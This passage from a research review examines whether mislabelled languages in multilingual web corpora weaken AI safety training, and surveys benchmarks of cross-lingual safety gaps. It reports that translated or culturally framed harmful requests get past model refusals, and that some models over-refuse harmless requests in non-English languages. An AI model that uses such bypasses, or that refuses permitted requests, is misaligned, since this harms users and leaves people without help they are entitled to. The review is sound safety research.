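Even a mid-sized language can have this problem. The largest defect that Šuppa and colleagues found in Slovak FineWeb2 was a content farm, a network of sites that mass-produce machine-generated text. It accounted for 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the corpus's documents and 12.3% of its words, and in one crawl from 2023 it reached 39% of the documents. The farm was many times larger than the Czech contamination. Better language identification would not have removed it, because on 87% of the farm's documents, three other identifiers all agreed that the language was Slovak.

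These cases complicate the hypothesis about safety, because a model could learn a language badly even from a corpus with hardly any wrong labels if the text is scripture, bot-written stubs or spam.

### Is the mislabelled text also harmful?

The audits that looked for harmful text mainly counted pornography, and one also counted offensive language. None counted instructions for making weapons or committing fraud, which are closer to what safety training teaches a model to refuse. The audits therefore test only part of the idea that wrong labels bring harmful text into a corpus.

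Kreutzer and colleagues found little offensive text, averaging at most 0.14% of lines in every dataset. Pornography was also rare except in CCAligned, where it made up 5.3% of the lines in an average corpus. They report that it exceeded 10% in 11 languages, but their language-by-language figures show only nine. The table gives two of the worst corpora, two fairly clean ones with a lot of pornography, and two poor ones with little. The remaining lines in each were faulty translations.

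| CCAligned corpus, paired with English | Correct | Wrong language | Not language | Pornographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 2% | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Wolof | 0% | 3% | 95% | 18% |
| Latvian | 59% | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| Afrikaans | 63% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Kurdish | 37% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| Fula | 0% | 8% | 92% | 2% |

The volunteers recorded language and pornography separately, so we cannot tell from the published percentages which lines had both faults, but arithmetic settles some cases. In Wolof, the volunteers must have marked most of the pornographic lines as not language, because the other categories together make up only 5% of the corpus. In Afrikaans, only 6% of lines were in the wrong language or not language, so at least half of the pornographic lines were in the right language.

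The audit did not show that language errors caused the pornography, and comparing the datasets suggests that other factors matter more. An average mC4 corpus had more text in the wrong language than an average CCAligned corpus (16% against 9%) but far less pornography (0.4% against 5.3%). One likely reason for the lower rate of pornography is that mC4's developers had removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities. The volunteers found no pornographic lines in mC4's Shona corpus, even though most of it was not Shona. In OSCAR, the highest rates of pornography were in French (5%), Dutch (4%) and Spanish (3%), where at least 98% of lines were in the right language.

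Kudugunta and colleagues also found their worst case in a very large language, Mandarin. Two of them inspected 20 documents in each of the 498 languages and noted pornography in 10. That count is probably too low, since the inspectors could not read most of the languages and would have missed pornography that was not obvious from names or web addresses. Mandarin had so much pornography that the team made a list of typical phrases and deleted every document containing one, which removed 17% of the Mandarin documents and 56% of the data by file size. They also found five corpora that were entirely in the wrong language, and renamed them or merged them into the right ones.

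The two most recent HPLT releases give a better test, because people who knew the languages recorded both pornography and wrong-language text. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) checked 22 languages in version 2 after removing sites on a list of adult web addresses. For most languages, pornography and wrong-language text each made up about 0% to 3% of documents. Wrong-language text was much more common in Asturian (31%), Scottish Gaelic (11%) and Norwegian Nynorsk (7%).

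Oepen and colleagues published a 95% confidence interval for each fault in version 3.0. The table shows the four languages with the most wrong labels and the two with the clearest signs of pornography.

| HPLT 3.0 corpus | Wrong language | Pornographic |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75% | 0% |
| Asturian | 19–31% | 0–1% |
| Croatian | 6–12% | 0–2% |
| Yoruba | 4–11% | 0–3% |
| Finnish | 0% | 2–4% |
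| Norwegian Bokmål | 0–3% | 2–7% |

Many documents in the Bosnian corpus were misfiled, but the sample contained no pornography, probably because most of the misfiled documents were ordinary Serbian pages. The result could be different for a label that is often applied to spam, as "Oromo" was in the crawl by Caswell and colleagues. None of the 23 languages seems to have had this problem, and Yoruba was the only African language among them.

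The Slovak audit comes closest to testing whether doubtful labels and harmful text occur in the same documents. Šuppa and colleagues found three overlapping groups of adult spam, the largest making up 0.39% of the corpus, and the native speaker confirmed 83% to 100% of the samples as defective. At least one other identifier disagreed with the Slovak label on at most 11% of the documents in any group. Deleting every document with a disputed label would therefore have left at least 89% of each group in the corpus.

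## By what routes could a wrong language label weaken safety training?

A language model normally doesn't receive language labels. Developers use them to filter out unwanted languages and to decide how much text from each language goes into pretraining, as Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConLID*. Both steps come before training, so if an identifier labels an English recipe as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, a model trained on that recipe learns the same English from it as it would have under the right label.

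The mathematics of pretraining shows where the label comes in. Training adjusts the model to make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ w(d) × Σ log p(token, given the earlier tokens in d)

The first sum runs over all documents, and the second runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document d. The model calculates the probability p from the text alone. The label affects only w(d), the number of times the document appears in training, which is 0 if a filter removes the document and 10 if the developer includes it ten times.

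Many translation models are an exception. They receive a tag for the target language, so a wrong label can directly cause errors.

A wrong label affects an ordinary language model only by changing which documents the model trains on and how often. Those changes could weaken refusals by leaving the model with a poor command of the language, letting harmful text past a filter, or repeating that text many times. Language errors could also spoil the examples that developers use for safety training.

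### Poorer command of the language

A model that learned little Swahili in pretraining may not connect a harmful request in Swahili with the English requests it learned to refuse. Wrong labels could contribute to this by putting Swahili pages under another label or keeping them out of every corpus, and by letting pages in other languages take up space in the Swahili corpus.

The choice of identifier affects which documents end up in a small corpus. Foroutan and colleagues compared GlotLID with their own identifier, ConLID, on samples of up to 10,000 FineWeb2 documents per language. The two agreed on 91% of documents in higher-resource languages but on only 59% in 273 low-resource ones. FineWeb2 has 2.9 million documents under those 273 labels, so if the samples are typical, the identifiers would disagree on about 1.2 million of them. The documents have no verified labels, so the comparison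 does not show which identifier is right.

The choice of language identifier also affected the single-language models that Penedo and colleagues trained, which had 1.46 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When neither identifier used a confidence threshold, models trained on text selected by GlotLID were better than those trained on text selected by the older fastText identifier in higher-resource languages, but slightly worse in lower-resource languages.

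This result does not fit the hypothesis well. GlotLID has labels for far more languages, and for several kinds of garbled text, so it can correctly label pages that an older identifier might label as Swahili. This should help most in lower-resource languages. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID anyway because of its coverage. But they tested only nine languages, and the two with the fewest resources, Swahili and Telugu, have far more web text than the languages with the worst contamination.

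Their experiments with confidence thresholds give the hypothesis more support. The table shows how models scored as the researchers removed more of the documents with the lowest confidence. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The two languages had different tests, so the columns are not comparable.

| Share of documents removed | Swahili score | Hindi score |
|---|---|---|
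| 0% | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 5% | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| 70% | 11.6 | not tested |

The Swahili model improved by nearly three points when 70% of its documents were removed, whereas the Hindi model lost a point when half were removed. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since the Swahili score rose and fell by about a point between the first three thresholds. Low confidence can also mean that a page is messy rather than mislabeled, so it is unclear how much of the Swahili gain came from removing text in other languages.

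Another reason to be careful with the Swahili result is that each model trained on 30 billion tokens from a single label, so every English page in the Swahili corpus took the place of a Swahili one. In a multilingual model that uses each language in its natural proportion, a mislabelled English page is just one more English page, and the model still trains on the same amount of Swahili.

#### Evidence from translation

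Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the performance of M2M-124, a translation model for 124 languages. Its developers had trained it on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. For the 21 languages with both an audit and a translation score, the researchers calculated how closely the ranking by translation quality matched the ranking by each property of the training data:

| Property of the training data | Correlation, translating into English | Correlation, translating from English |
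|---|---|---|
| Share of correct lines | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Amount of data | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Share correct × amount of data | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The amount of correct text predicted translation quality best. The share of correct lines was a weaker predictor, and its correlation of 0.32 with quality for translation from English could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Large corpora also tend to be cleaner, so part of the 0.44 may really be an effect of size. A standard formula estimates what remains after allowing for this. It needs the correlation between size and correctness, which was 0.53 across the audited CCAligned corpora. If the same figure holds for these 21 languages, the remaining correlation is:

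(0.44 − 0.66 × 0.53) / √((1 − 0.66²) × (1 − 0.53²)) ≈ 0.14

This estimate is rough because the 0.53 comes from a different set of languages. It suggests that the share of correct lines adds little once the amount of data is known, though multiplying the two improves the prediction slightly, from 0.66 to 0.73.

The audit also counted a line as incorrect if its two sentences did not match, and these mismatches were far more common in these datasets than wrong languages. Translation models such as M2M-124 receive language tags, so wrong labels may harm them more than they would harm an ordinary language model.

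#### Retraining on cleaner text

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, tried improving the text itself. They continued pretraining Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on Chichewa, a widely spoken language of Malawi. They trained one version on the Chichewa text from FineWeb2 as published, and another after a language model had rewritten each document to fix its formatting, clarity and structure and remove harmful material.

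| Text used for further pretraining | Average Chichewa score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.95 |
| FineWeb2 text as published | 48.77 |
| FineWeb2 text after rewriting | 49.44 |
| Rewritten FineWeb2 text, plus English educational text and its Chichewa translation | 51.82 |

For Chichewa, adding more text helped much more than rewriting it. The published text raised the average by almost nine points, and rewriting it added less than one. Adding the English and translated text gained another 2.4 points.

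This did not test language labels, though. The rewriting dealt mainly with badly written or badly formatted text, and FineWeb2's filters had already processed the corpus. A language whose corpus is mostly in another language could benefit much more from cleaning.

#### From language skills to refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals. The evidence for a link to refusals comes mainly from comparisons between languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists uneven pretraining coverage among the main causes of weaker safety. In one of those studies, by Shen and colleagues, models followed instructions less reliably and gave more unsafe answers in lower-resource languages.

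That pattern fits the hypothesis, but a shortage of text alone could also produce it. Poorer command of a language also doesn't always lead to more harm, because a model that can barely process a request may fail to refuse it and still be unable to give a useful answer.

Another study in the review suggests that some models can process a language well enough to refuse harmful requests in it, but their safety training does not carry over to that language. Liang and colleagues looked for the small set of weights responsible for most of a model's safety behaviour, then edited the model so that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced internal patterns more like those that lead to refusal in a high-resource language. Attacks in the low-resource languages succeeded less often, and general reasoning hardly changed. The edit added no new text in those languages, so at least part of the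 weakness could be reduced without cleaner pretraining data.

Training a model on a new language may also weaken its safety if it happens after safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan, who fine-tuned safety-trained models on new languages. The models became less safe even when all the new text was harmless. A developer who adds clean Chichewa text to a safety-trained model could therefore improve its Chichewa but weaken its refusals.

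### The wrong harm filter

Some developers filter harmful text separately in each language, using the label to choose the filter. A harmful English page with the wrong label might then bypass the English filter.

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and a national computing centre, shows how a wrong language label could weaken safety training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The training examples came mostly from a dataset that rates text for violence and abuse and for four types of bias, including racial and religious. Any example that scored above zero counted as toxic, and the developers balanced the set so that half the examples were toxic.

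XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual network, converted each web document into a list of numbers. A small classifier for the document's language then converted those numbers into a toxicity score. The developers deleted the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

The developers ran the English classifier on FineWeb, an English collection, and the other eight on the matching parts of FineWeb2. FineWeb2 has no English part, so any English page that slips into it has another language's label, and the English classifier never scores it. A page labelled "German" would go through the German classifier, which might still recognise toxic English because XLM-RoBERTa handles many languages. But a page labelled "Dagbani" would go through no toxicity classifier. The developers used no quality or toxicity filters outside the 20 languages with the most data, because the other languages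 had so little text to spare.

A filter that deletes a fixed 5% of documents can also fail within a covered language. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, it would delete 50. If 30 of the 50 highest-scoring documents are mislabelled spam, the filter deletes the spam but keeps 30 genuine documents that it would otherwise have removed.

#### A filter with the same error as the identifier

FineWeb2's developers found a case of a language filter failing on mislabelled text, although the filter was for quality rather than toxicity. After language identification, they had about 2 terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, which was suspicious for a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. By comparison, the entire finished FineWeb2 dataset is 20 terabytes.

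Most of the text turned out to be English and German. The pipeline was meant to filter out such text by requiring every document to contain at least two common Dagbani words. But the developers had compiled the word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often copy English articles to translate later. The list therefore included many English words, and most of the English pages passed.

Penedo and colleagues suspect that the same Wikipedia pages helped cause the wrong labels, since developers often train identifiers on Wikipedia. If so, the filter shared the identifier's error and was a poor check on it. Penedo and colleagues cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, which removed more than 99% of the documents labelled Dagbani.

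#### How much harmful text could get through?

Document counts from Foroutan and colleagues suggest a limit on how much toxic English could escape filtering under the labels for the smallest languages. The 273 low-resource labels cover 2.9 million of the roughly 4.5 billion documents in FineWeb2. If all 2.9 million were English and 5% were toxic enough for the English filter to delete, there would be 145,000 toxic documents, or about 0.003% of the collection. The true number is surely lower, though other labels without a toxicity filter cover more text and could include more toxic English.

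Some filters do not depend on the language label. FineWeb2 removes sites on its list of adult web addresses before it identifies the language, so a wrong label cannot keep a listed site in the dataset. Apertus had no toxicity filter for Dagbani, so toxic text in Dagbani would have stayed in its data even if the labels had been correct.

The filter also targets abuse and bias, whereas safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A politely written guide to making a weapon could pass the English classifier even if its language is labeled correctly.

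mC4's developers removed pages containing words from lists of obscenities, but it is less clear how labels affected this filter. Kreutzer and colleagues do not say whether a page's label determined which words applied. If the developers checked every page against every list, a wrong label would not have changed which pages they removed.

The audit does suggest that the filter worked better in large languages. OSCAR had no such filter, so it offers a rough comparison:

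| Share of pornographic lines | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every language equally | 0.48% | 0.36% |
| Counting every sentence equally | 1.63% | 0.08% |

mC4's rate was only a quarter lower than OSCAR's in the first row, but about twenty times lower in the second, which mostly reflects large languages. Wrong labels could explain part of this contrast, but so could a shortage of obscenity lists for small languages. The audits also covered different languages and only about 100 lines per language, so small differences between the rates mean little.

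### Repetition

Developers often give small languages more weight than their share of the data, so that the model learns at least some of each. A common method is to raise each language's number of documents to a power below 1 and sample the languages in proportion to the results. This also gives more weight to any mislabelled text in the small corpora.

Here is an invented example. A developer has a billion English documents and 10,000 documents labelled as language L. Of those 10,000, 9,000 are actually English, and 5% of the 9,000 are toxic, which makes 450 toxic documents. The developer uses a power of 0.3:

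- English gets a weight of 1,000,000,000^0.3, or about 501.
- L gets a weight of 10,000^0.3, or about 16.
- L's share of training is therefore 16 / (501 + 16), or about 3%, although it has only 0.001% of the documents.

Each document labelled L appears about 3,000 times as often as a document labelled English. The ratio is (English corpus size / L corpus size)^(1 − sampling power), which here is 100,000^0.7, or 3,162. The next table shows how quickly the ratio changes with the sampling power.

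| Sampling power | Appearances of an L document for each appearance of an English one | Total appearances of the 450 toxic documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural proportions) | 1 | 450 |
| 0.7 | 32 | about 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 316 | about 142,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,162 | about 1.4 million |

To put 1.4 million in context, suppose that 5% of the correctly labelled English was also toxic and that a filter removed 95% of the toxic part. This would leave 2.5 million toxic documents, each appearing about once. The 450 mislabelled documents would then increase the model's exposure to toxic English by more than half.

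In practice, the effect should be much smaller, because a developer is unlikely to repeat the same page thousands of times. With a limit of ten repetitions, the 450 documents would appear 4,500 times, which adds about 0.2% to the 2.5 million. Some developers do not favour small languages at all. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the languages of FineWeb2 in their natural proportions for Apertus, as the developers of the South African corpus MzansiText did. FineWeb2's own tenfold repetition depends on how many copies of a page exist online, not on how small its language is.

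A more basic problem is that a model learns mainly about English from toxic English. If this text weakened refusals, the effect would probably be at least as strong in English as in L, so the safety gap between the two languages would stay the same or shrink. The mechanism would be more plausible if the mislabelled text were in a language closely related to L, because more of what the model learned might carry over to L.

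#### Crowding out genuine text

Repetition could do more damage by leaving less room for the genuine text. Let g be the share of documents labelled L that really are in L, n the total number with that label, and a the sampling power. The label gets a weight of n^a, and the genuine documents get a share g of that weight. If the developer removed all the wrong documents, the genuine ones would have a weight of (gn)^a to themselves. Dividing the first amount by the second gives:

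g × n^a / (gn)^a = g^(1 − a)

In the example, g is 0.1 and a is 0.3, so the result is 0.1^0.7, or about 0.2. The model gets about a fifth as much training on genuine L as it would with a clean corpus. If half the documents were genuine, it would get 62% as much. At a sampling power of 1, the result is always 1, so the mislabeled documents don't reduce the training on genuine L.

A limit on repetition also reduces this loss. If genuine documents reach the limit of ten appearances with or without the contamination, the model trains on the same amount of L. The loss is therefore likely to be greatest for languages that have enough text to stay below the limit but still get extra weight. It would weaken safety training by leaving the model with a poorer command of the language rather than by exposing it to toxic text.

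### Wrong-language safety examples

Language errors can also affect safety training directly. Few people have written safety examples in low-resource languages, so developers often translate English ones or ask a model to write new ones. Some of these examples may be in the wrong language. Developers can check for this with a language identifier, but it may also reject good examples.

A developer might want to translate a request for bomb-making instructions, paired with a refusal, into Chichewa. If the translation program leaves both parts in English, the model learns nothing new about Chichewa, and the Chichewa dataset is smaller than it appears. If only the refusal stays in English, the model still learns to refuse the Chichewa request, though perhaps in a language the user cannot read. Either error is likely to leave Chichewa speakers with less protection, but neither teaches the model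 to comply.

Models sometimes answer in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues mention this failure, known as "accidental translation", as a reason to test models on free writing as well as multiple-choice questions.

A model can write a low-resource language very badly. Zamir and colleagues asked several models to translate into Chichewa and scored how closely the letters and words matched a human translation, from 0 to 100. All three base versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3 that they tested scored below 3, while the researchers' own best base model scored 49. A score below 3 is too low for the output to have been mostly usable Chichewa, but it doesn't show whether the models wrote another language, repeated themselves or produced nothing. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

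The researchers did not rely on such models to translate their training examples. They first compared translation systems by translating 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back. Microsoft's Azure Translator preserved the sentences best, scoring 68 on the same scale, compared with 34 for Gemma-3.

This round-trip test needs no human translations, but it can fail to detect output in the wrong language. A system that returns an English sentence unchanged on both trips gets a perfect score without writing any Chichewa.

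A language check would catch an untranslated sentence, but it would also discard some good examples. Suppose an identifier recognises 90% of genuine Chichewa texts, and every part of an example must pass. The check would keep about 81% of good examples that contain a request and one answer, and about 73% of those that contain a request and two answers to compare. These figures assume that errors in the parts are independent, but an unusual style, such as slang or a mix of languages, might cause the identifier to reject all the parts together. The check would probably discard genuine examples in these styles most often, although real users write that way too.

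#### Can a few bad examples matter?

The review by Lemofouet and colleagues includes two experiments on flawed training examples, though neither concerns language errors. In the first, Paul and colleagues translated preference examples into Hindi and kept the translations with the best automatic scores. A model trained on 40,000 selected examples did at least as well as one trained on 200,000 unselected ones. They selected for translation quality, so the experiment does not show how many examples were in the wrong language or what effect those had.

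In the second study, researchers used refusals written by one model to train others in several languages. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points. The cause was a set of answers that were neither clear refusals nor clear help, and removing them reduced the damage. Safety training can thus make a model less safe when its examples are unclear. But an English refusal to a Chichewa request is still a clear refusal, so it may do much less harm.

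Translation can also spoil an example. When a program translates slang or insults literally, a harmful request may become harmless or lose its meaning. A language identifier would not detect this fault, because the translation can still be in the right language. The review describes work by Ge and colleagues on translations into Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, that preserve the harmful meaning.

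A direct test would count the wrong-language examples in a safety dataset, then train one model with them and another without them. It would also count the good examples that the language check rejected. The experiments above make it plausible that such errors matter, but don't measure how much.

### Measured and inferred steps

In the table below, "measured" means that researchers tested the step itself, and "inferred" means that the step follows from a pipeline's design, a calculation or a related finding.

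| Route | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer command of the language | The choice of identifier changes what a small corpus contains | Measured |
| Poorer command of the language | Better selection of text improves the model's command of the language | Measured in small single-language models, with mixed results |
| Poorer command of the language | Better command makes refusals more reliable | Inferred from comparisons between languages |
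| Wrong harm filter | Mislabelled text passes a filter meant for another language | Measured for Dagbani with a quality filter; inferred for toxicity filters |
| Wrong harm filter | The toxic text that gets through weakens refusals in the labelled language | Inferred |
| Repetition | Extra weight for small languages multiplies mislabelled text | Inferred from a calculation; limits on repetition would greatly reduce it |
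| Repetition | Repeated toxic English weakens refusals more in the labelled language than in English | Inferred, and doubtful |
| Repetition | Mislabelled text leaves less training for the genuine language | Inferred from a calculation |
| Wrong-language safety examples | Wrong-language examples enter the data, or language checks remove good ones | Inferred |
| Wrong-language safety examples | Flawed examples make a model less safe | Measured for ambiguous refusals; inferred for language errors |

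## How much less safe are models in low-resource languages?

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), 79% of the requests got past its safeguards in low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English. A request counted toward the 79% if it worked in any of four languages, though people often quote the figure as if it applied to a single language. The highest rate for one language was 53%, for Zulu. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found four widely used models much less safe outside English.

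Many newer models are still less safe in low-resource languages than in English, though the gap is usually smaller, and some are less safe in English than in other languages. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The cross-lingual safety gap is this rate in a given language minus the rate in English for the same requests. A model that answers 10% of the requests in English and 25% in Hausa has a gap of 15 percentage points.

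### A test in 79 languages

In the broadest test, *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) gave ten widely used models the same requests in English and 78 low-resource languages. Welo Data, the company that ran the test, took the requests from five public test sets, translated them with commercial software and had people check samples of the translations. An automatic grader then rated more than 210,000 replies, or about 265 per model and language. Welo Data sells evaluations of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025) describes an earlier version of the work.

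Migone looked only at requests that had received a safe reply in English. After translation, between 21.9% and 44.4% of them received an unsafe reply, depending on the model. This "bypass rate" can be much larger than the safety gap. The invented example below, with 100 requests to one model, shows why.

| | Harmful reply in Hausa | Safe reply in Hausa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply in English | 5 | 5 | 10 |
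| Safe reply in English | 20 | 70 | 90 |

The bypass rate is 20 out of 90, or 22%. But the harmful compliance rate rises by only 15 points, from 10% to 25%, because five requests changed from harmful replies to safe ones. A model with no gap can still have a high bypass rate. If it gave harmful replies to a random 20% of requests in each language, its bypass rate would also be 20%.

Welo Data also reported the differences in percentage points. The most affected models had an unsafe reply rate 20 to 25 points higher in low-resource languages than in English. The least affected models had a rate less than 6 points higher, but they often gave unsafe replies in English too.

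The study is weak evidence about which model is safest. Migone calculated the bypass rates from the same replies in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe reply were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Swahili, and in the Nilo-Saharan family than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the unsafe rate in the Indo-European languages were 20%, it would be about 29% to 32% in the other two families. Migone's later analysis could not separate the ordering of families that the models shared from the effects of broken translations. The effect of each family also varied between models, and this variation remained after every check. All ten models received the same translations, so bad translations alone are unlikely to explain it.

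### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

The most careful small study had native speakers grade the models' responses instead of using an automatic grader. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 228 of the requests to reflect life in Nigeria and adapted the rest from existing tests. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin.

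Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 replies, or 120 for each model in each language.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
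| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the largest gap. It refused 47% of the requests in English but 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful replies was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba. With 120 replies per language, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's 5-point gap in Pidgin could easily be due to chance.

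Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the Yoruba requests and was no more harmful in Yoruba than in English. It refused somewhat less often in Yoruba (55% against 69% in English), but a smaller share of its other replies was harmful. So a model can be about as safe in Yoruba as in English, at least on this test.

Llama 3.3 70B refused about as often in Pidgin as in English (36% against 38%), yet its rate of harmful replies was nearly twice as high in Pidgin. The difference came from the requests it did not refuse, where 48% of its replies were harmful in Pidgin, compared with 26% in English.

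When asked for harmful instructions, the six models on average refused 52% of requests and gave harmful replies to 27%, in both English and Pidgin. Requests for stereotypes about ethnic or religious groups were the most likely to succeed in Pidgin, at 44%. The Pidgin gap therefore came from abusive and political content.

### The West African benchmark LSR

A much smaller test reports larger gaps. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, measured how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmful requests in English and four West African languages:

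| Language | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| English | about 90% |
| Yoruba | about 55% |
| Igbo | about 50% |
| Hausa | about 40% |
| Igala | about 35% |

The order roughly follows how much text each language has online. But there were only 14 requests per language, so each request accounts for about 7 percentage points, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests.

Faruna also proposes a measure called refusal centroid drift, the proportional drop in a model's refusal rate from English to another language. The formula is 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English). For Igala this gives 1 − 0.35/0.90, or 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is the English rate minus the Igala rate. The values for the other three languages have the same discrepancy.

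A more serious problem is that the English requests were blunt, while the others had a cultural or fictional setting, which can make a model more willing to answer in any language. Faruna reports that such settings also raised compliance in English, but that language mattered more. The published results do not include separate English rates for the two kinds of request, so the size of each effect is unknown.

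### LinguaSafe and other tests of open models

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, compared nine models in 12 languages. Their "vulnerability score" averages a model's result on a multiple-choice test of whether it recognises harmful content and its rate of unsafe answers in conversation. A higher score is worse. The table shows the mean score of all nine models, and the individual scores of three of them, in six of the languages.

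| Language | Amount of web text | Mean of nine models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 24.9 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 34.7 |
| Chinese | High | 29.1 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 36.4 |
| Thai | Medium | 28.8 | 18.6 | 5.9 | 38.7 |
| Hungarian | Medium | 31.2 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| Malay | Low | 27.9 | 19.9 | 26.6 | 33.0 |
| Bengali | Low | 32.7 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 47.0 |

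Eight of the nine models did worse in Bengali than in English. But the models had a better average in Malay, the other low-resource language, than in Chinese or Hungarian. If a shortage of text were the only cause of weak safety, they should have done much better in Chinese than in Malay. The scores are not strictly comparable, though, because part of the test consists of original text from each language, so the questions differ.

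Differences also appear among languages with plenty of text. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) gave models 15,000 requests in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and found that many models were inconsistent across the five. Related languages can differ too. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), three models were fairly stable in Hindi and Marathi but less reliable in Kannada and Gujarati, where one model gave harmful replies to more than 45% of requests.

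Newer open models have gaps as well. On one of the two test sets in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against Olmo, Gemma and two versions of Apertus. Against the Llama model in the same test, requests succeeded most often in English.

Rewriting requests to suit the local culture, instead of just translating them, had no consistent effect on safety. It made the smaller Apertus model less safe in all eight languages that the paper uses as examples, but made three other models safer in most of them.

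### The strongest models

There is much less evidence on the most capable models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on 670 English requests with scores on the same requests in four languages including English, where 1 is perfectly safe:

| Model | English | All four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
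| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had no measurable gap. The other 12 models in the full comparison lost 0.03 on average. These figures slightly understate the gaps because the second column includes the English results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, averaged 0.12 below its English score across all four languages, so it averaged 0.16 below in the three other than English.

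A perfect score in four languages is encouraging, but it may not hold in smaller languages. It also means the requests were too easy for these two models to reveal a difference. Harder requests, including deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, could still reveal one.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model could score perfectly on all these tests by refusing everything, so some studies also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The test questions typically sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

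*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models on 250 harmless questions in 12 languages. One model refused 6.4% of them in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in each of the other 11 languages. Its refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed across languages, so by the usual measure it has almost no safety gap, even though it refuses harmless questions two to four times as often in the other languages as in English.

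Over-refusal can also explain a surprisingly good safety score. In LinguaSafe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability scores in Thai and Arabic were at most about half its English score. Ning and colleagues found that the model was also oversensitive in these languages, and they suggest that its safety training included too few borderline examples in Thai and Arabic.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was hard to attack but refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. Only a few models, such as Qwen3.5-27B on one of the test sets, gave few harmful replies and also refused few harmless requests.

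Over-refusal matters for the hypothesis about language labels because a model with a poor command of a language may be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Depending on what it does when unsure, it could become too permissive or too strict, and a test that uses only harmful requests would detect only excessive permissiveness.

### How a test can invent or hide a gap

#### Bad translations

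Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and found that most multilingual tests start from English requests, which many developers translate by machine without checking the translations.

When Ning and colleagues had a language model translate requests without further checks, 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. After automatic correction and human review, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

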